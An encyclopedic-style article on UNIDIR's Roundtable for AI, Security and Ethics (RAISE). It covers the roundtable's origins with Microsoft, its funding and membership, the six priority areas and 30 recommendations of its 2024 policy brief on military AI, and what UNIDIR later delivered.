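# UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)

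## What RAISE is, how it began and who pays for it

The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) is a forum in which company staff, researchers, officials and members of civil society discuss the use of artificial intelligence in security and defence. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), based in Geneva, leads RAISE and launched it with Microsoft in March 2024. RAISE does not make rules or negotiate on behalf of governments. Its members have met in private, and UNIDIR has published recommendations from their talks. UNIDIR also holds public events under the RAISE name, including a yearly conference.

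### UNIDIR and the talks among states

The president of France proposed an international institute for disarmament research in 1978, and UNIDIR opened in Geneva two years later within the UN's training and research institute (United Nations, 1991). A General Assembly resolution made it autonomous in 1982. The resolution also provided for voluntary funding "from States and public and private organizations", according to a later United Nations budget paper, so private funding has been allowed since then. The Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters acts as UNIDIR's board of trustees. UNIDIR reports to the General Assembly every year, and the Assembly's disarmament committee formally considers its work every five years (UNIDIR, 2020).

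Because UNIDIR is autonomous, it has very little money of its own. The UN's regular budget supplied about $786,000 of the $12.7 million that UNIDIR received in 2025. According to the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), that sum paid for the director, one executive officer, quarterly briefings for diplomats and three events outside the richer countries. Almost everything else, including the work on AI, depends on voluntary donations.

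Three sets of talks among states form the background to RAISE. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly handles disarmament and international security and includes every UN member. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons, governments have spent years discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States also lead the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which are held outside the UN and took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026.

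When RAISE began, multilateral talks on military AI dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons systems. According to UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025), this was the case until the General Assembly adopted a broader resolution in late 2024. Armed forces also use AI for intelligence, logistics and advice to commanders, which didn't fit easily into a negotiation about autonomous weapons.

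### Why UNIDIR wanted companies in the room

UNIDIR's fullest argument for the roundtable is in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a policy brief by two of its staff, Afina and Persi Paoli (2024), that followed the first meeting. They begin by noting that private firms carry out a significant portion of AI research and supply much of the investment. Governments that write rules without those firms may ask for things that engineers cannot deliver, or miss risks that only developers can see. Yet states and non-state actors had no established framework for working together on AI in defence. In a July 2023 policy paper, the Secretary-General had already called for states to involve industry, academia and civil society when they drew up norms for military AI.

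The case for technical advice is hard to dispute, but it is less clear that it required a new body, since companies could already take part in REAIM, where Microsoft later co-hosted a session. A summit cannot easily offer continuity, however, and Afina and Persi Paoli accordingly described RAISE as a multi-year initiative. They also expected the exchange to build trust across "geopolitical tensions, industrial rivalry and competition", a much more ambitious claim for which the brief offers little evidence.

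According to UNIDIR's *RAISE* page, the roundtable aims to lay the foundation for "robust global AI governance" and to encourage compliance with ethical norms and applicable law. The first meeting had the narrower aim of reviewing how armed forces and security services were using AI and picking areas in which RAISE could develop guidance. UNIDIR began with the military domain because governments were already active in it. The Seoul summit was six months away, and the United States had issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI the previous November. RAISE was to take up national, environmental and human security gradually.

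Some of that widening has since happened, at least in public discussion. At a RAISE session in June 2025, speakers and audience members moved from discussing battlefield advice to authenticating AI-generated video and using algorithms to distribute humanitarian aid, according to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025).

### From Bellagio to the Internet Governance Forum

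The first roundtable took place in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center, a conference venue in northern Italy. According to UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024), the web page that introduces the policy brief, most participants came from industry and the research community, and "select government representatives" were added because the REAIM summit was approaching. The participants settled on six priority areas, including data practices and the human element in the use of AI.

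A second roundtable followed in Seoul on 4–6 September 2024. UNIDIR held it just before the REAIM summit, which opened in the same city on 9 September, to connect the two discussions. According to UNIDIR's *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (2024), participants were to analyse current approaches to AI in defence, apply the six priorities to real settings and agree a workplan for the coming months. At the summit itself, UNIDIR and Microsoft co-hosted a breakout session on the same six themes. Within half a year, the agenda of a private meeting in Italy had reached the programme of an intergovernmental summit, which is good evidence of access but not of any change in a government's position.

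On 24 October 2024 the organisers held a lunchtime side event for RAISE in New York, during the First Committee's annual session. Side events are not part of the Committee's proceedings. Anyone with a pass to UN headquarters could register. UNIDIR's *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics* (2024) lists the speakers, who came from UNIDIR, Microsoft, the Kenyan defence ministry, the UN's disarmament office and the Dutch mission. At the event, the organisers presented RAISE as complementing and supporting the multilateral process.

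The hour-long session on 26 June 2025 was part of the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy held that year in Norway. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR moderated. Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Michael Karimian of Microsoft and Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross joined online and took questions from the floor. Digital Watch published a transcript, which shows RAISE members in conversation in much more detail than UNIDIR's notices of the two closed meetings do.

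UNIDIR's RAISE page lists no closed roundtable after the Seoul meeting. It does list the Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, a public event with editions in March 2025 and June 2026 that UNIDIR convenes "under the RAISE umbrella". On the public record, RAISE began as a small private group that met twice in its first year and has since appeared mainly through open events.

### Membership and confidentiality

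UNIDIR lists 26 members and their employers on the same page, and adds that others have chosen not to appear. It does not say how many members are unlisted or what kinds of organisation they work for. It also does not mention fees, payment for members or an admission procedure, but it gives an email address for people who want to contribute. The only explicit rule is that participation "does not confer, nor imply a specific position on security and defence issues".

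That rule makes it easier for people from rival countries, or from an army and a humanitarian organisation, to meet. It also means that appearing on the list does not commit a person, let alone their government or employer, to the recommendations. In the policy brief, Afina and Persi Paoli similarly take sole responsibility for the views expressed and separate them from those of the UN, UNIDIR and its sponsors.

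The two closed meetings are unevenly documented. The brief on Bellagio, by two UNIDIR researchers, describes the outcome. UNIDIR's event page for Seoul, written before the meeting, gives the dates, the purpose and the partnership with Microsoft. It has no account of what the participants decided. These sources show what the group intended to discuss, but not who objected to what.

UNIDIR's assessment of its own project has grown more confident. In 2024 UNIDIR wrote that it intended the roundtable "to establish itself as" the neutral, trusted and independent platform in its field. By May 2025 UNIDIR's *RAISE* page stated that the roundtable was that platform. UNIDIR's annual report to the General Assembly, *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2025), called RAISE the UN system's first multi-stakeholder platform on AI in defence and security.

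### The money

Afina and Persi Paoli name two supporters of RAISE, the Republic of Korea and Microsoft. Both also appear among the funders of UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, which prepared the brief, as do Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. UNIDIR's annual accounts list what each donor gave to the institute as a whole, with no separate line for RAISE.

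| Period | Microsoft | Republic of Korea | UNIDIR's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $12.9 million |
| 2024 | $215,000 | $470,000 | $14.3 million |
| 2025 | $250,000 | $453,400 | $12.7 million |
| January–March 2026 | $30,000 | $424,564 | $8.9 million |

The first row comes from UNIDIR's report for 2023, which lists Microsoft as a donor before RAISE existed. Microsoft's contribution rose by only $15,000 in the year RAISE launched, so the full amount should not be treated as the cost of the roundtable. Korea's contribution grew almost sixfold in the year Seoul hosted the REAIM summit, and some of that money may have gone to preparations for the summit, which the brief also lists as receiving Korean support. Microsoft's low figure for early 2026 covers only one quarter, and later payments could change it.

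Microsoft has provided only around 2 per cent of UNIDIR's voluntary income in each full year, but in 2025 it gave more than France, the United States, Russia or China, four of the five permanent members of the Security Council. UNIDIR reported that the number of its private and non-State donors had risen from two to nine in 2024. Microsoft gave about three quarters of the roughly $290,000 that came from those nine.

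Meanwhile, money was becoming scarcer. The United States froze funding in early 2025, which immediately affected six staff positions, and its contribution fell from about $1.8 million in 2024 to $150,000 in 2025. UNIDIR stopped creating posts, offered shorter contracts for vacant ones and limited travel to essential trips.

The shortage also affected RAISE. At the Internet Governance Forum, Jingjie He praised UN platforms as neutral spaces but observed that those like RAISE "do face funding issues". Jingjie He also recalled that Afina had worried about the project's sustainability at the first meeting He attended, and thought that members and others should collectively bring resources to it. Afina replied that UNIDIR relies on voluntary contributions and thanked He for noting "the dire situation that we're facing today", according to Digital Watch's transcript. Ten months later, UNIDIR's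 *Call for financial contributions* (2026) invited donations of any size towards the 2026 conference and offered to put donors' logos on the event's web page.

### Microsoft as donor, member and supplier

Microsoft co-founded RAISE, helps to pay for UNIDIR and has two people on RAISE's public list of members, as many as UNIDIR has. It also sells software and cloud computing to armed forces, including those of the United States. Any serious rules on military AI would affect its customers, and some could affect its own products. Microsoft therefore has a possible conflict of interest, whatever the intentions of the people involved.

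A sponsor in this position could benefit without dictating conclusions. It could gain from the choice of subjects, from a preference for voluntary standards over binding ones, or from appearing beside a UN institute as a responsible company. Afina and Persi Paoli openly acknowledge the last benefit in the policy brief. They write that companies which take part will affirm their commitment to responsible innovation, and so increase trust "among shareholders, policymakers and users".

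At the 2025 forum session, Karimian justified the industry's participation by arguing that companies often encounter the risks of AI first, because they build and deploy the systems, and can tell governments which safeguards are technically feasible. He also accepted that companies have duties of documentation, auditing, and due diligence from design to decommissioning. A judge from the Supreme Court of Egypt asked about the imbalance of power between technology companies in rich countries and the people in poorer ones who bear the consequences, including civilians killed in wars where AI-enabled weapons are in use. According to Digital Watch's summary, the panel answered that everyone concerned shares responsibility. That is true, but it does not settle how much influence a company should have over a discussion of its own obligations.

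UNIDIR has a reasonable case for its independence. Its founding terms allow private contributions, its trustees come from a UN advisory board, and it publishes the amount that each donor gives. Its income comes from dozens of sources, including governments that disagree on most other matters. Since 2023 it has applied revised guiding principles to its dealings with private donors, although the passages on private funding in its annual reports mention these principles without giving their terms. A forum on military AI would also be much less useful if no large developer took part.

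The last argument justifies giving Microsoft a seat but not taking its money, which is a separate decision. The 2 per cent figure is also less reassuring than it seems, because it is Microsoft's share of funding for the whole institute, most of which works on nuclear arms, small arms, space and other subjects far from RAISE. The company's share of the roundtable's funding could be several times as large. Donors tightly earmarked 59 per cent of UNIDIR's donor revenue in 2024 and 44 per cent in 2025, meaning that they largely fixed its purpose in advance. In its report for 2023, UNIDIR described the decline of unearmarked funding as a threat to the autonomy of its research. A budget for RAISE and the terms of Microsoft's grants would do more to answer the question than any general statement of neutrality.

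### The Centre of Excellence

On 17 June 2026, the day before its second global conference, UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security (the Centre). In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), the institute's director, Robin Geiss, and the head of its technology programme, Giacomo Persi Paoli, describe the Centre as the umbrella for all its work on AI and security. They plan research on subjects such as AI agents and biosecurity, practical guidance for national defence strategies, and more engagement, particularly with industry. Switzerland and Pakistan joined UNIDIR in a briefing on the morning of the launch, at which UNIDIR (2026) invited offers of support and expressions of interest in taking part.

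UNIDIR runs the Centre. An advisory council provides expert input, and a consultative Forum is open to interested governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society groups, according to UNIDIR's page on the Centre. The Forum's purpose is similar to the one UNIDIR set for RAISE in 2024, which was to give officials a standing place to talk with companies and researchers. But the Forum is much more open than RAISE, which has not published a list of its members or explained how to join.

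This leaves the position of RAISE uncertain. Geiss and Persi Paoli did not mention it in the launch interview, and UNIDIR's annual report for 2025 covers the global conference and a proposed framework for industry behaviour without naming the roundtable. But UNIDIR has not retired it. In November 2026 UNIDIR (2026) published a page for an event on the Centre's first six months, and the site menu on that page lists RAISE separately under the Centre, next to the conference and the industry framework. The listing does not show that the group still meets.

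## The six priority areas and what became of the recommendations

RAISE's main publication, and the only one UNIDIR lists on the roundtable's page, is the policy brief that UNIDIR issued before the Seoul summit of September 2024. The participants at Bellagio chose the six priority areas, and Afina and Persi Paoli then wrote the text, which contains 30 recommendations. They do not say which recommendations came from the participants or whether anybody objected, so the recommendations may owe more to UNIDIR than the choice of areas does.

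### Knowledge and trust

The first priority area is building a knowledge base, starting with vocabulary. Government experts discussing LAWS struggled over definitions in the early years of their talks, and Afina and Persi Paoli conclude that universal definitions are unattainable and that endless argument about them can delay progress. They propose a "living" lexicon instead, which would record how different states and agencies use words such as "autonomy" and "control". UNIDIR would also keep a taxonomy of risks and harms, and use both to find out where states agree. They also recommend that states, companies and foundations pay for the expert meetings behind this work, with seed money in 2024–2025, the only dates given in any of the 30 recommendations.

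The second area is trust, which the brief divides into trust in and among states, trust in the technology and trust in people. Suppose an army buys software that picks out military vehicles in drone footage. Neighbouring governments will want assurance about how the army intends to use it. The operators need to know that it works in the terrain where they will fight, not only on the supplier's test images. They also have to trust the commander who decides to deploy it and the engineers who tested it. Gaining one kind of trust does not guarantee the others, and a neighbour that distrusts the army may be more alarmed if the software is accurate.

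Most of the recommendations on trust concern governments. States should give companies and armed forces incentives to comply with agreed norms, publish their positions on how international law applies, and recognise one another's regulations. The brief also recommends translating legal requirements into technical ones that engineers can use, but does not specify who should do this.

Afina and Persi Paoli also call for ways to monitor and verify compliance, but leave a serious gap by not explaining how verification would work. Joon Baek of Columbia University told UNIDIR's 2025 conference that nuclear activity leaves physical traces that outsiders can detect, whereas AI capabilities do not (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026, *Benchmark I*). Baek thought computer chips would be easiest to monitor, because few manufacturers make them and they carry serial numbers. But states would need to build some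 trust before they could verify anything.

### Repeated legal reviews

The brief's most concrete proposal on trust builds on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under that article, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

Unlike a rifle, an AI system may change substantially after its review. If the supplier retrains the vehicle-recognition software on new footage, it may start to make different mistakes. The lawyers' approval then applies to a version the army no longer uses. Afina and Persi Paoli therefore recommend repeating the review throughout the system's life.

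The brief overstates one part of its argument when it describes AI systems as "ever-learning". It cites AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that Google DeepMind trained through reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to obtain rewards. However, AlphaGo developed its strategies in training, and many systems stay fixed after training until somebody updates them. There is still a case for repeated reviews, since an update or a new operating environment can make an old review obsolete. But these points suggest that states should tie reviews to defined changes as well as to the calendar. States would then have to decide how large a change requires a new review, which the brief leaves open.

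### People and data

The third area is the human element. Governments have used many phrases for the human role in automated warfare, including "meaningful human control" and "human in the loop", without agreeing on what they mean. Afina and Persi Paoli prefer to examine what people do at each stage. For instance, designers determine what an operator can see and override, and training determines whether the operator understands the system's limits. This work costs money that some states may not have, so the brief recommends including it in the cost of developing and buying a system.

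The other recommendations include training for operators and commanders, and a legal study of how much human oversight particular uses require, with targeting as the main example. The most ambitious recommendation is for RAISE to help establish a global network of scientists that would develop affordable technical tools, such as test beds, and make them available to everyone.

The legal study might not produce the answer its supporters expect. Afina and Mannsperger report that, at the 2025 conference, Afina noted an argument that humanitarian law contains "no specific and precise obligation" concerning the human element. On this view, the law holds states and individuals responsible for what they do with a system but does not specify how closely a person must supervise it. If that is correct, states that want a fixed level of supervision will have to negotiate one.

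The fourth area, data practices, covers where data come from and how people buy, clean and use them. In the brief's clearest example of bias, a man with a rifle may usually be a fighter in one region, while civilians in another may carry rifles by custom. A system trained on images from the first region could mark civilians in the second as targets. Better data would reduce such errors but would not settle who is a lawful target, because carrying a weapon does not by itself make a person one.

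On data governance, the brief recommends that governments and companies divide responsibilities through joint guidelines. It also calls for verifiable standards for the sources and handling of data, a platform for exchanging good practice, and regular human rights assessments alongside the legal reviews. According to Afina and Mannsperger, a Dutch defence official told the 2025 conference that data governance accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the effort of getting an AI system to work.

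### From design to disposal

The fifth area, life cycle management, means governing a system from design to retirement. Developers can build in legal and ethical requirements from the start, which adds cost but makes it easier for a state to buy the product without breaking its obligations. Buyers must connect the new system to older equipment and keep a backup for critical functions. Afina and Persi Paoli ask states, companies and researchers to adopt life cycle policies. They also want procurement guidelines that set out what each party owes the others, including assistance after the sale.

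The brief describes the end of a system's life as especially neglected. An army might sell an unwanted target-recognition program abroad to a buyer who may not know how it was used, and an outdated program may behave unpredictably in a new setting. A careless sale could also give the technology to people who should not have it. Software is harder to dispose of than a tank because copies can survive after the original is retired. The brief recommends shared procedures for identifying ageing systems and managing or replacing them, for example through export controls, but does not assign the task to anyone.

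Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross made a fuller argument for the life cycle approach at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. Drew mainly argued that governance cannot be added after a system is finished. In one hypothetical case, developers train a model for distributing aid on data from rich countries. Testers check it away from the communities that will receive the aid, so they miss the problem. When aid workers deploy the model, it passes over marginalised groups. The errors compound at each stage, and a check at the end cannot remove them.

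In Drew's second case, a developer chooses a complex proprietary model when a simpler one would do, and aid workers then cannot explain to people why one group receives help and another does not. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Drew also warned against treating the life cycle as a conveyor belt on which staff tick boxes, especially when an organisation reuses a system for another purpose.

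These examples concern aid rather than weapons, but the reasoning applies to both. A lawyer who reviews a finished targeting system can reject it, but can do little to repair the data behind it. Late review is still necessary because it may be a state's last chance to refuse a dangerous system, but it is not enough. Drew's simplified scheme of development, validation and deployment omits retirement, which the brief had singled out for attention.

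### Destabilization

The sixth area is how AI could destabilize international relations, including through arms races, disinformation, and the spread of military technology to malicious groups. Afina and Persi Paoli acknowledge that there is no consensus on what causes this destabilization or how to respond. They suggest that "nightmare scenarios" that many countries fear could give rivals some common ground.

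The brief recommends a study of the subject and a platform, possibly with a steering agency or task forces, to follow new threats. It also calls for safeguards on technology transfer that still leave room for fair access to AI. Finally, it proposes norms for states, companies and other organisations, with consequences for irresponsible behaviour. The norms could be a voluntary code or, "should there be appetite", a treaty. The brief leaves undecided whether anyone would have to comply, which is probably the most important political question it raises.

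### The case for a broad first document

Afina and Persi Paoli want "red lines" for military AI that prohibit more than the uses that are already illegal, but they name none. They insist that the lines must rest on evidence and warn against exaggerated fears. Requiring evidence guards against bans on imaginary dangers, but it also makes it difficult to prohibit a use before it has harmed anyone. Afina and Mannsperger note more specific proposals, such as the UN Secretary-General's call for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law.

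Some in RAISE's own circle disagree with the decision not to pursue agreed definitions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, a RAISE member, told the 2025 conference that governance requires a shared glossary. In talks between Chinese and American experts, confusion had persisted because one Chinese term covers both "AI safety" and "AI security". Afina's own later report with Mannsperger states: "Without agreed definitions and measurable standards, normative convergence remains superficial".

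These views can be reconciled. Diplomats can discuss military AI without a universal definition of autonomy, and a lexicon recording different usages would have helped with the Chinese term. Contracts and safety tests need more precise definitions. For example, an army cannot reject software as unreliable until it has decided how often the software may fail.

The lack of assigned responsibility is harder to defend. Five of the 30 recommendations call for a study of some kind without specifying who should carry it out. Only the lexicon, the taxonomy and the comparison of states' positions are clearly UNIDIR's responsibility.

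Still, a first document from such a mixed group had good reasons to be broad. A list of forbidden uses might have kept rivals from cooperating at all, and the General Assembly had not yet taken up military AI as a whole. Afina and Persi Paoli present their text as a foundation for more detailed work on each area. That was a fair defence in 2024, but how well it holds up depends on whether that work followed.

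### What UNIDIR has delivered

By late 2026 UNIDIR had published work related to several of the recommendations, but little of it under RAISE's name.

| Recommendation of 2024 | Position in late 2026 | Responsible for the work |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | Still a planned output in June 2026 | UNIDIR, through the Centre |
| Taxonomy of risks | Absent from RAISE's listed publications and the Centre's announced priorities | UNIDIR, according to the brief |
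| National policies and strategies | Draft guidelines in 2024, final version in October 2026 | UNIDIR |
| Guidance on international law | Scenarios on autonomous weapons published; a wider manual under way elsewhere | UNIDIR; the Asser Institute |
| Procurement guidelines | Research on buyers' priorities; guidance promised in the industry framework | UNIDIR |
| Procedures for retiring systems | No dedicated RAISE publication | Nobody named |
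| Global network of scientists | Absent from RAISE's page and the Centre's announced priorities | RAISE was to help start it |

The lexicon is the clearest case of delay. UNIDIR promised it in the brief, and had already published a lexicon for space security in 2023. When UNIDIR launched the Centre in June 2026, it still listed an AI security lexicon among the things the Centre "will produce".

The national strategy guidelines are the most substantial finished item. *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (Afina, 2024) set out an early version for comment. When UNIDIR released the draft, it explained that most national AI strategies excluded defence or barely mentioned it, even though the Secretary-General had urged states to develop strategies for the responsible use of AI. The final text, *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (UNIDIR,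 2026), covers technical, legal and political considerations. It supports the brief's call for clear national policies, but UNIDIR introduced the project as its own programme of work and did not attribute it to RAISE.

The brief asked for comprehensive legal guidance, perhaps a manual. UNIDIR has produced something narrower, a collection of scenarios that explores how autonomous weapons might be used and where complying with the law would be difficult. It announced the collection in *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026). The Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, is separately preparing a manual on the international law that applies to AI in warfare. Klaudia Klonowska, who manages that project, first presented it in public at UNIDIR's 2025 conference, according to Afina and Mannsperger.

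Progress on procurement has been partial. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports on five regional consultations and includes figures on which assurances matter most when buying different military AI systems. These figures could inform guidelines but not replace them. In mid-2026 Arguello, an outside expert, was still asking for practical help. *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* calls for supplier checks, analysis of red lines and secure decommissioning, and offers five questions for governments to ask before signing a contract. All three requests match points in the 2024 brief, which suggests that the need was real and that nobody had yet fully met it.

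UNIDIR staff have also worked on data governance and norms of behaviour. *Bytes and Battles*, a paper by Afina and Grand-Clément, covers data governance, and UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) examines earlier discussions of cybersecurity for lessons on norms. Both topics match RAISE's priorities, but this is weak evidence that the roundtable caused the work. Afina co-wrote the brief and the data paper, and also wrote the draft strategy guidelines and the regional report, so the common themes may come from one researcher's continuing interests as much as from the group.

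### The industry framework

The project most closely connected to RAISE is a planned code of conduct for companies. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes voluntary principles and practical guidelines that the institute is developing with the UN human rights office. These would give companies a common standard for design, data, testing and support after deployment, and give governments a clearer idea of what to expect from a responsible supplier. The framework is also meant to draw on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted unanimously by the Human Rights Council in 2011, which set out companies' responsibility to respect human rights.

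UNIDIR lists RAISE among the initiatives on which the framework will build. Each of the framework's three named contributors has at least one person on the public list of RAISE members: Microsoft has Kaja Ciglic and Michael Karimian, Hitachi America has Kazuo Noguchi, and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation has Atsushi Ikegami. Eric Mongelard of the UN human rights office is also a member. RAISE therefore probably helped UNIDIR find partners, although Microsoft was already a donor before the roundtable existed. The overlap does not show that RAISE members designed the framework together.

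All three named contributors are based in the United States or Japan, a narrow start for a process that UNIDIR describes as cross-regional. Others chose not to be listed, so the full group may be more varied. Contributing does not imply endorsement or create any binding commitment, so a company can help write the guidelines without promising to follow them.

Companies that help to write their own standards may also make them too easy to meet. In *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examine this risk in multilateral policymaking generally. They accept that industry's expertise is useful, but argue that formal control over decisions does not make states independent. Officials must also know enough to set the terms on which companies take part.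 The human rights office's role offers UNIDIR's framework some protection, and voluntary guidelines could gain real force if defence ministries wrote them into contracts. If no ministry did so, companies could cite the framework in their publicity and ignore its more expensive requirements.

UNIDIR launched the process of writing the framework at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, but its accounts of the framework's progress have been inconsistent. On 12 February 2026 UNIDIR (2026) announced that it had "launched" the framework itself, after a closed meeting with industry representatives about risks, misuse and gaps in assurance. In the same announcement it sought collaborators to help develop the framework, which it described as "proposed" on its website. Afina and Mannsperger clarified this in June, when they listed the launch of a project for a framework "to be developed" with the human rights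 office.

Progress since then is less clear. By August 2026, UNIDIR's website described the framework without the word "proposed" and stated that it "provides a practical and actionable voluntary guideline". This is weak evidence that the framework was finished, because the earlier page used almost the same words about a text that did not yet exist. The clearest statement on its progress is the one from June, when the guidelines had not yet been written.

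## Who takes part, and what passes between Americans, Chinese and others

UNIDIR's public list of RAISE members, which had 26 names in September 2026, is incomplete but is the best available evidence of who takes part. UNIDIR lists members' employers, not their nationalities, so the table sorts members by main employer and where that employer is based.

| Main employer | Members | Location |
|---|---|---|
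| University or research institute | 13 | China 2, UK 2, US 2; one each in Ecuador, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore and South Africa |
| Company | 6 | US 3, UK 2, Japan 1 |
| UN body or the Red Cross | 4 | Geneva |
| Government ministry | 2 | Kenya, Netherlands |
| None (independent researcher) | 1 | Not given |

The company row includes Atsushi Ikegami, whom UNIDIR lists under both a Japanese defence foundation and Fujitsu's defence business.

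Five members work for American institutions: Kaja Ciglic and Michael Karimian of Microsoft, Kazuo Noguchi of Hitachi America, Robert Wilson of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and Nate Allen of the Africa Center for Strategic Studies. Wilson and Allen are probably closer to the armed forces than their employers' names suggest. Wilson's laboratory has long done research for the US military, and the US Defense Department set up Allen's center.

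Two members work in China. Xiao Qian is vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and deputy director of its Center for International Security and Strategy. Jingjie He is a postdoctoral researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and has studied the use of AI to analyse satellite images. Vadim Kozyulin heads a research centre at Russia's Diplomatic Academy. India and Pakistan have one member each: Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation and Anum Khan of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad. Raúl Salgado Espinoza teaches international relations in Ecuador. Afina told the Internet Governance Forum that RAISE also had an expert from Namibia, presumably Kristophina Shilongo, an independent researcher.

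### Who is missing

The group is less varied in the companies it includes. Nobody on the list works for a Chinese company, or for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. RAISE's listed members rely on Microsoft, two Japanese groups and two small British firms for knowledge of what engineers can deliver. None of these companies can explain how a leading Chinese developer tests its models or what that developer would refuse to sell to an army.

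The two ministry officials are Eline Bötger of the Dutch foreign ministry and Jamal Mohamed Hassan of the Kenyan defence ministry. Both governments were already committed to REAIM. The Netherlands hosted its first summit, and Kenya hosted its African consultations in 2024 and 2025. South Korea, which helps fund RAISE, has nobody on the list, and nobody is listed as representing the American, Chinese or Russian government.

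Unlisted members may fill some of these gaps, since a company with military customers might not want its participation made public. The listed affiliations can also be incomplete. UNIDIR lists Pak Shun Ng as a non-resident fellow at the National University of Singapore, but Afina and Mannsperger write that Ng was at Singapore's defence ministry in March 2025, when Ng explained the country's approach to military AI at UNIDIR's conference. Ng may have changed jobs or held both posts at once. Either way, at least two members have government jobs.

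### RAISE and Track II dialogue

Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track I. In a Track II dialogue, people without official positions discuss matters on which their governments disagree. They can suggest a compromise that a diplomat could not mention without appearing to make an offer, and their governments can disown it if it proves unpopular. RAISE is a looser version of Track II, because it includes a few officials and many people whose countries have no particular dispute with one another.

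The Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, run a dialogue on AI and international security that is Track II in the stricter sense. It involves two countries, whereas RAISE's listed members work in more than a dozen. Xiao Qian's position at the Tsinghua centre links the two groups, although UNIDIR does not describe Xiao's part in the Brookings talks.

In a bilateral dialogue, experts can concentrate on dangers specific to the two countries, such as how each navy would react if the other's uncrewed vessel malfunctioned at close range. RAISE needs subjects that also matter to countries like Kenya and Ecuador, which helps to explain why its 2024 brief dealt with general matters such as data and training. However, its members can also hear from countries that may buy military AI, or face it in a war, but take no part in a bilateral dialogue.

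A narrower group can also be more precise about a danger between rival powers than RAISE's brief is. In December 2024, experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council met in Geneva to discuss AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) sets out the principles they considered. Human operators would keep control of every nuclear decision, and a state that used probabilistic AI to detect threats would need another source to check the result against. The organisers also acknowledged that meaningful transparency would require verification that did not seem practical in the short term.

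In February 2026 UNIDIR staff met representatives of the Tsinghua centre during the REAIM summit in A Coruña. They discussed confidence-building measures for military AI, such as exchanging information or setting up hotlines so that states are less likely to misread one another. According to UNIDIR, they emphasised the centre's dialogue with Brookings and identified ways to cooperate further.

UNIDIR described the meeting as building on "ongoing collaboration" through RAISE, which is some evidence that the contacts made in the roundtable outlasted its two closed meetings of 2024. UNIDIR named no measure that the two sides favoured and mentioned no American participant, so its description is not evidence of a negotiation.

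### What the Chinese, Russian and Singaporean speakers argued

The fullest Chinese statement at a RAISE-related event came from Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador in Geneva, who was not part of the group. Speaking for the government at UNIDIR's conference in March 2025, Shen argued that the main problem in governing AI is a lack of trust. Without trust, Shen said, each major power will develop AI in isolation, with no shared norms and little knowledge of what the others are doing.

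Shen blamed this partly on export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to contain China's development. Governments often justify the controls by arguing that any transfer of technology could strengthen the buyer's armed forces. In Shen's view, that reasoning deepens distrust if nobody challenges it, and reported pressure on third countries to restrict their own sales deepens it further. The eventual result would be separate AI industries with separate rules, and existing talks, such as those on LAWS, would lose the common ground they depend on. Afina and Mannsperger report that Shen also argued that gaps in development lead to gaps in security, so wider access to AI would itself make the world safer.

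This is partly true, but it is also an argument for selling China more chips. An American official could reply that the controls are a response to existing distrust, or that slowing China's military progress is worth some loss of trust. Afina and Mannsperger's survey of national approaches contains no such reply. It covers the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China, but not the United States. China was able to make its case at the conference, but the published account does not show an exchange between the two countries.

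At the same conference, Kozyulin also complained that only invited states adopt REAIM's texts, so not every country is represented. Russia has an obvious interest in preferring a forum where it has a seat by right, but some other states in UNIDIR's 2025 regional consultations also questioned whether a forum outside the UN could sustain talks among governments in the long term. Kozyulin's complaint applies less to RAISE, which also selects its participants but does not ask governments to adopt anything.

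Ng was concerned about what smaller states learn from outside experts. Singapore objects to training that covers only the risks of military AI and sometimes leads towards calls for bans. It wants governments to understand the opportunities too, and to reach their own conclusions with their own specialists. Ng also wanted training to reach policymakers, commanders and diplomats, who often receive technical and legal material in a form they cannot use. The United States and China are unlikely to put these concerns at the top of a bilateral agenda, which is a good reason to include countries such as Singapore in the discussion.

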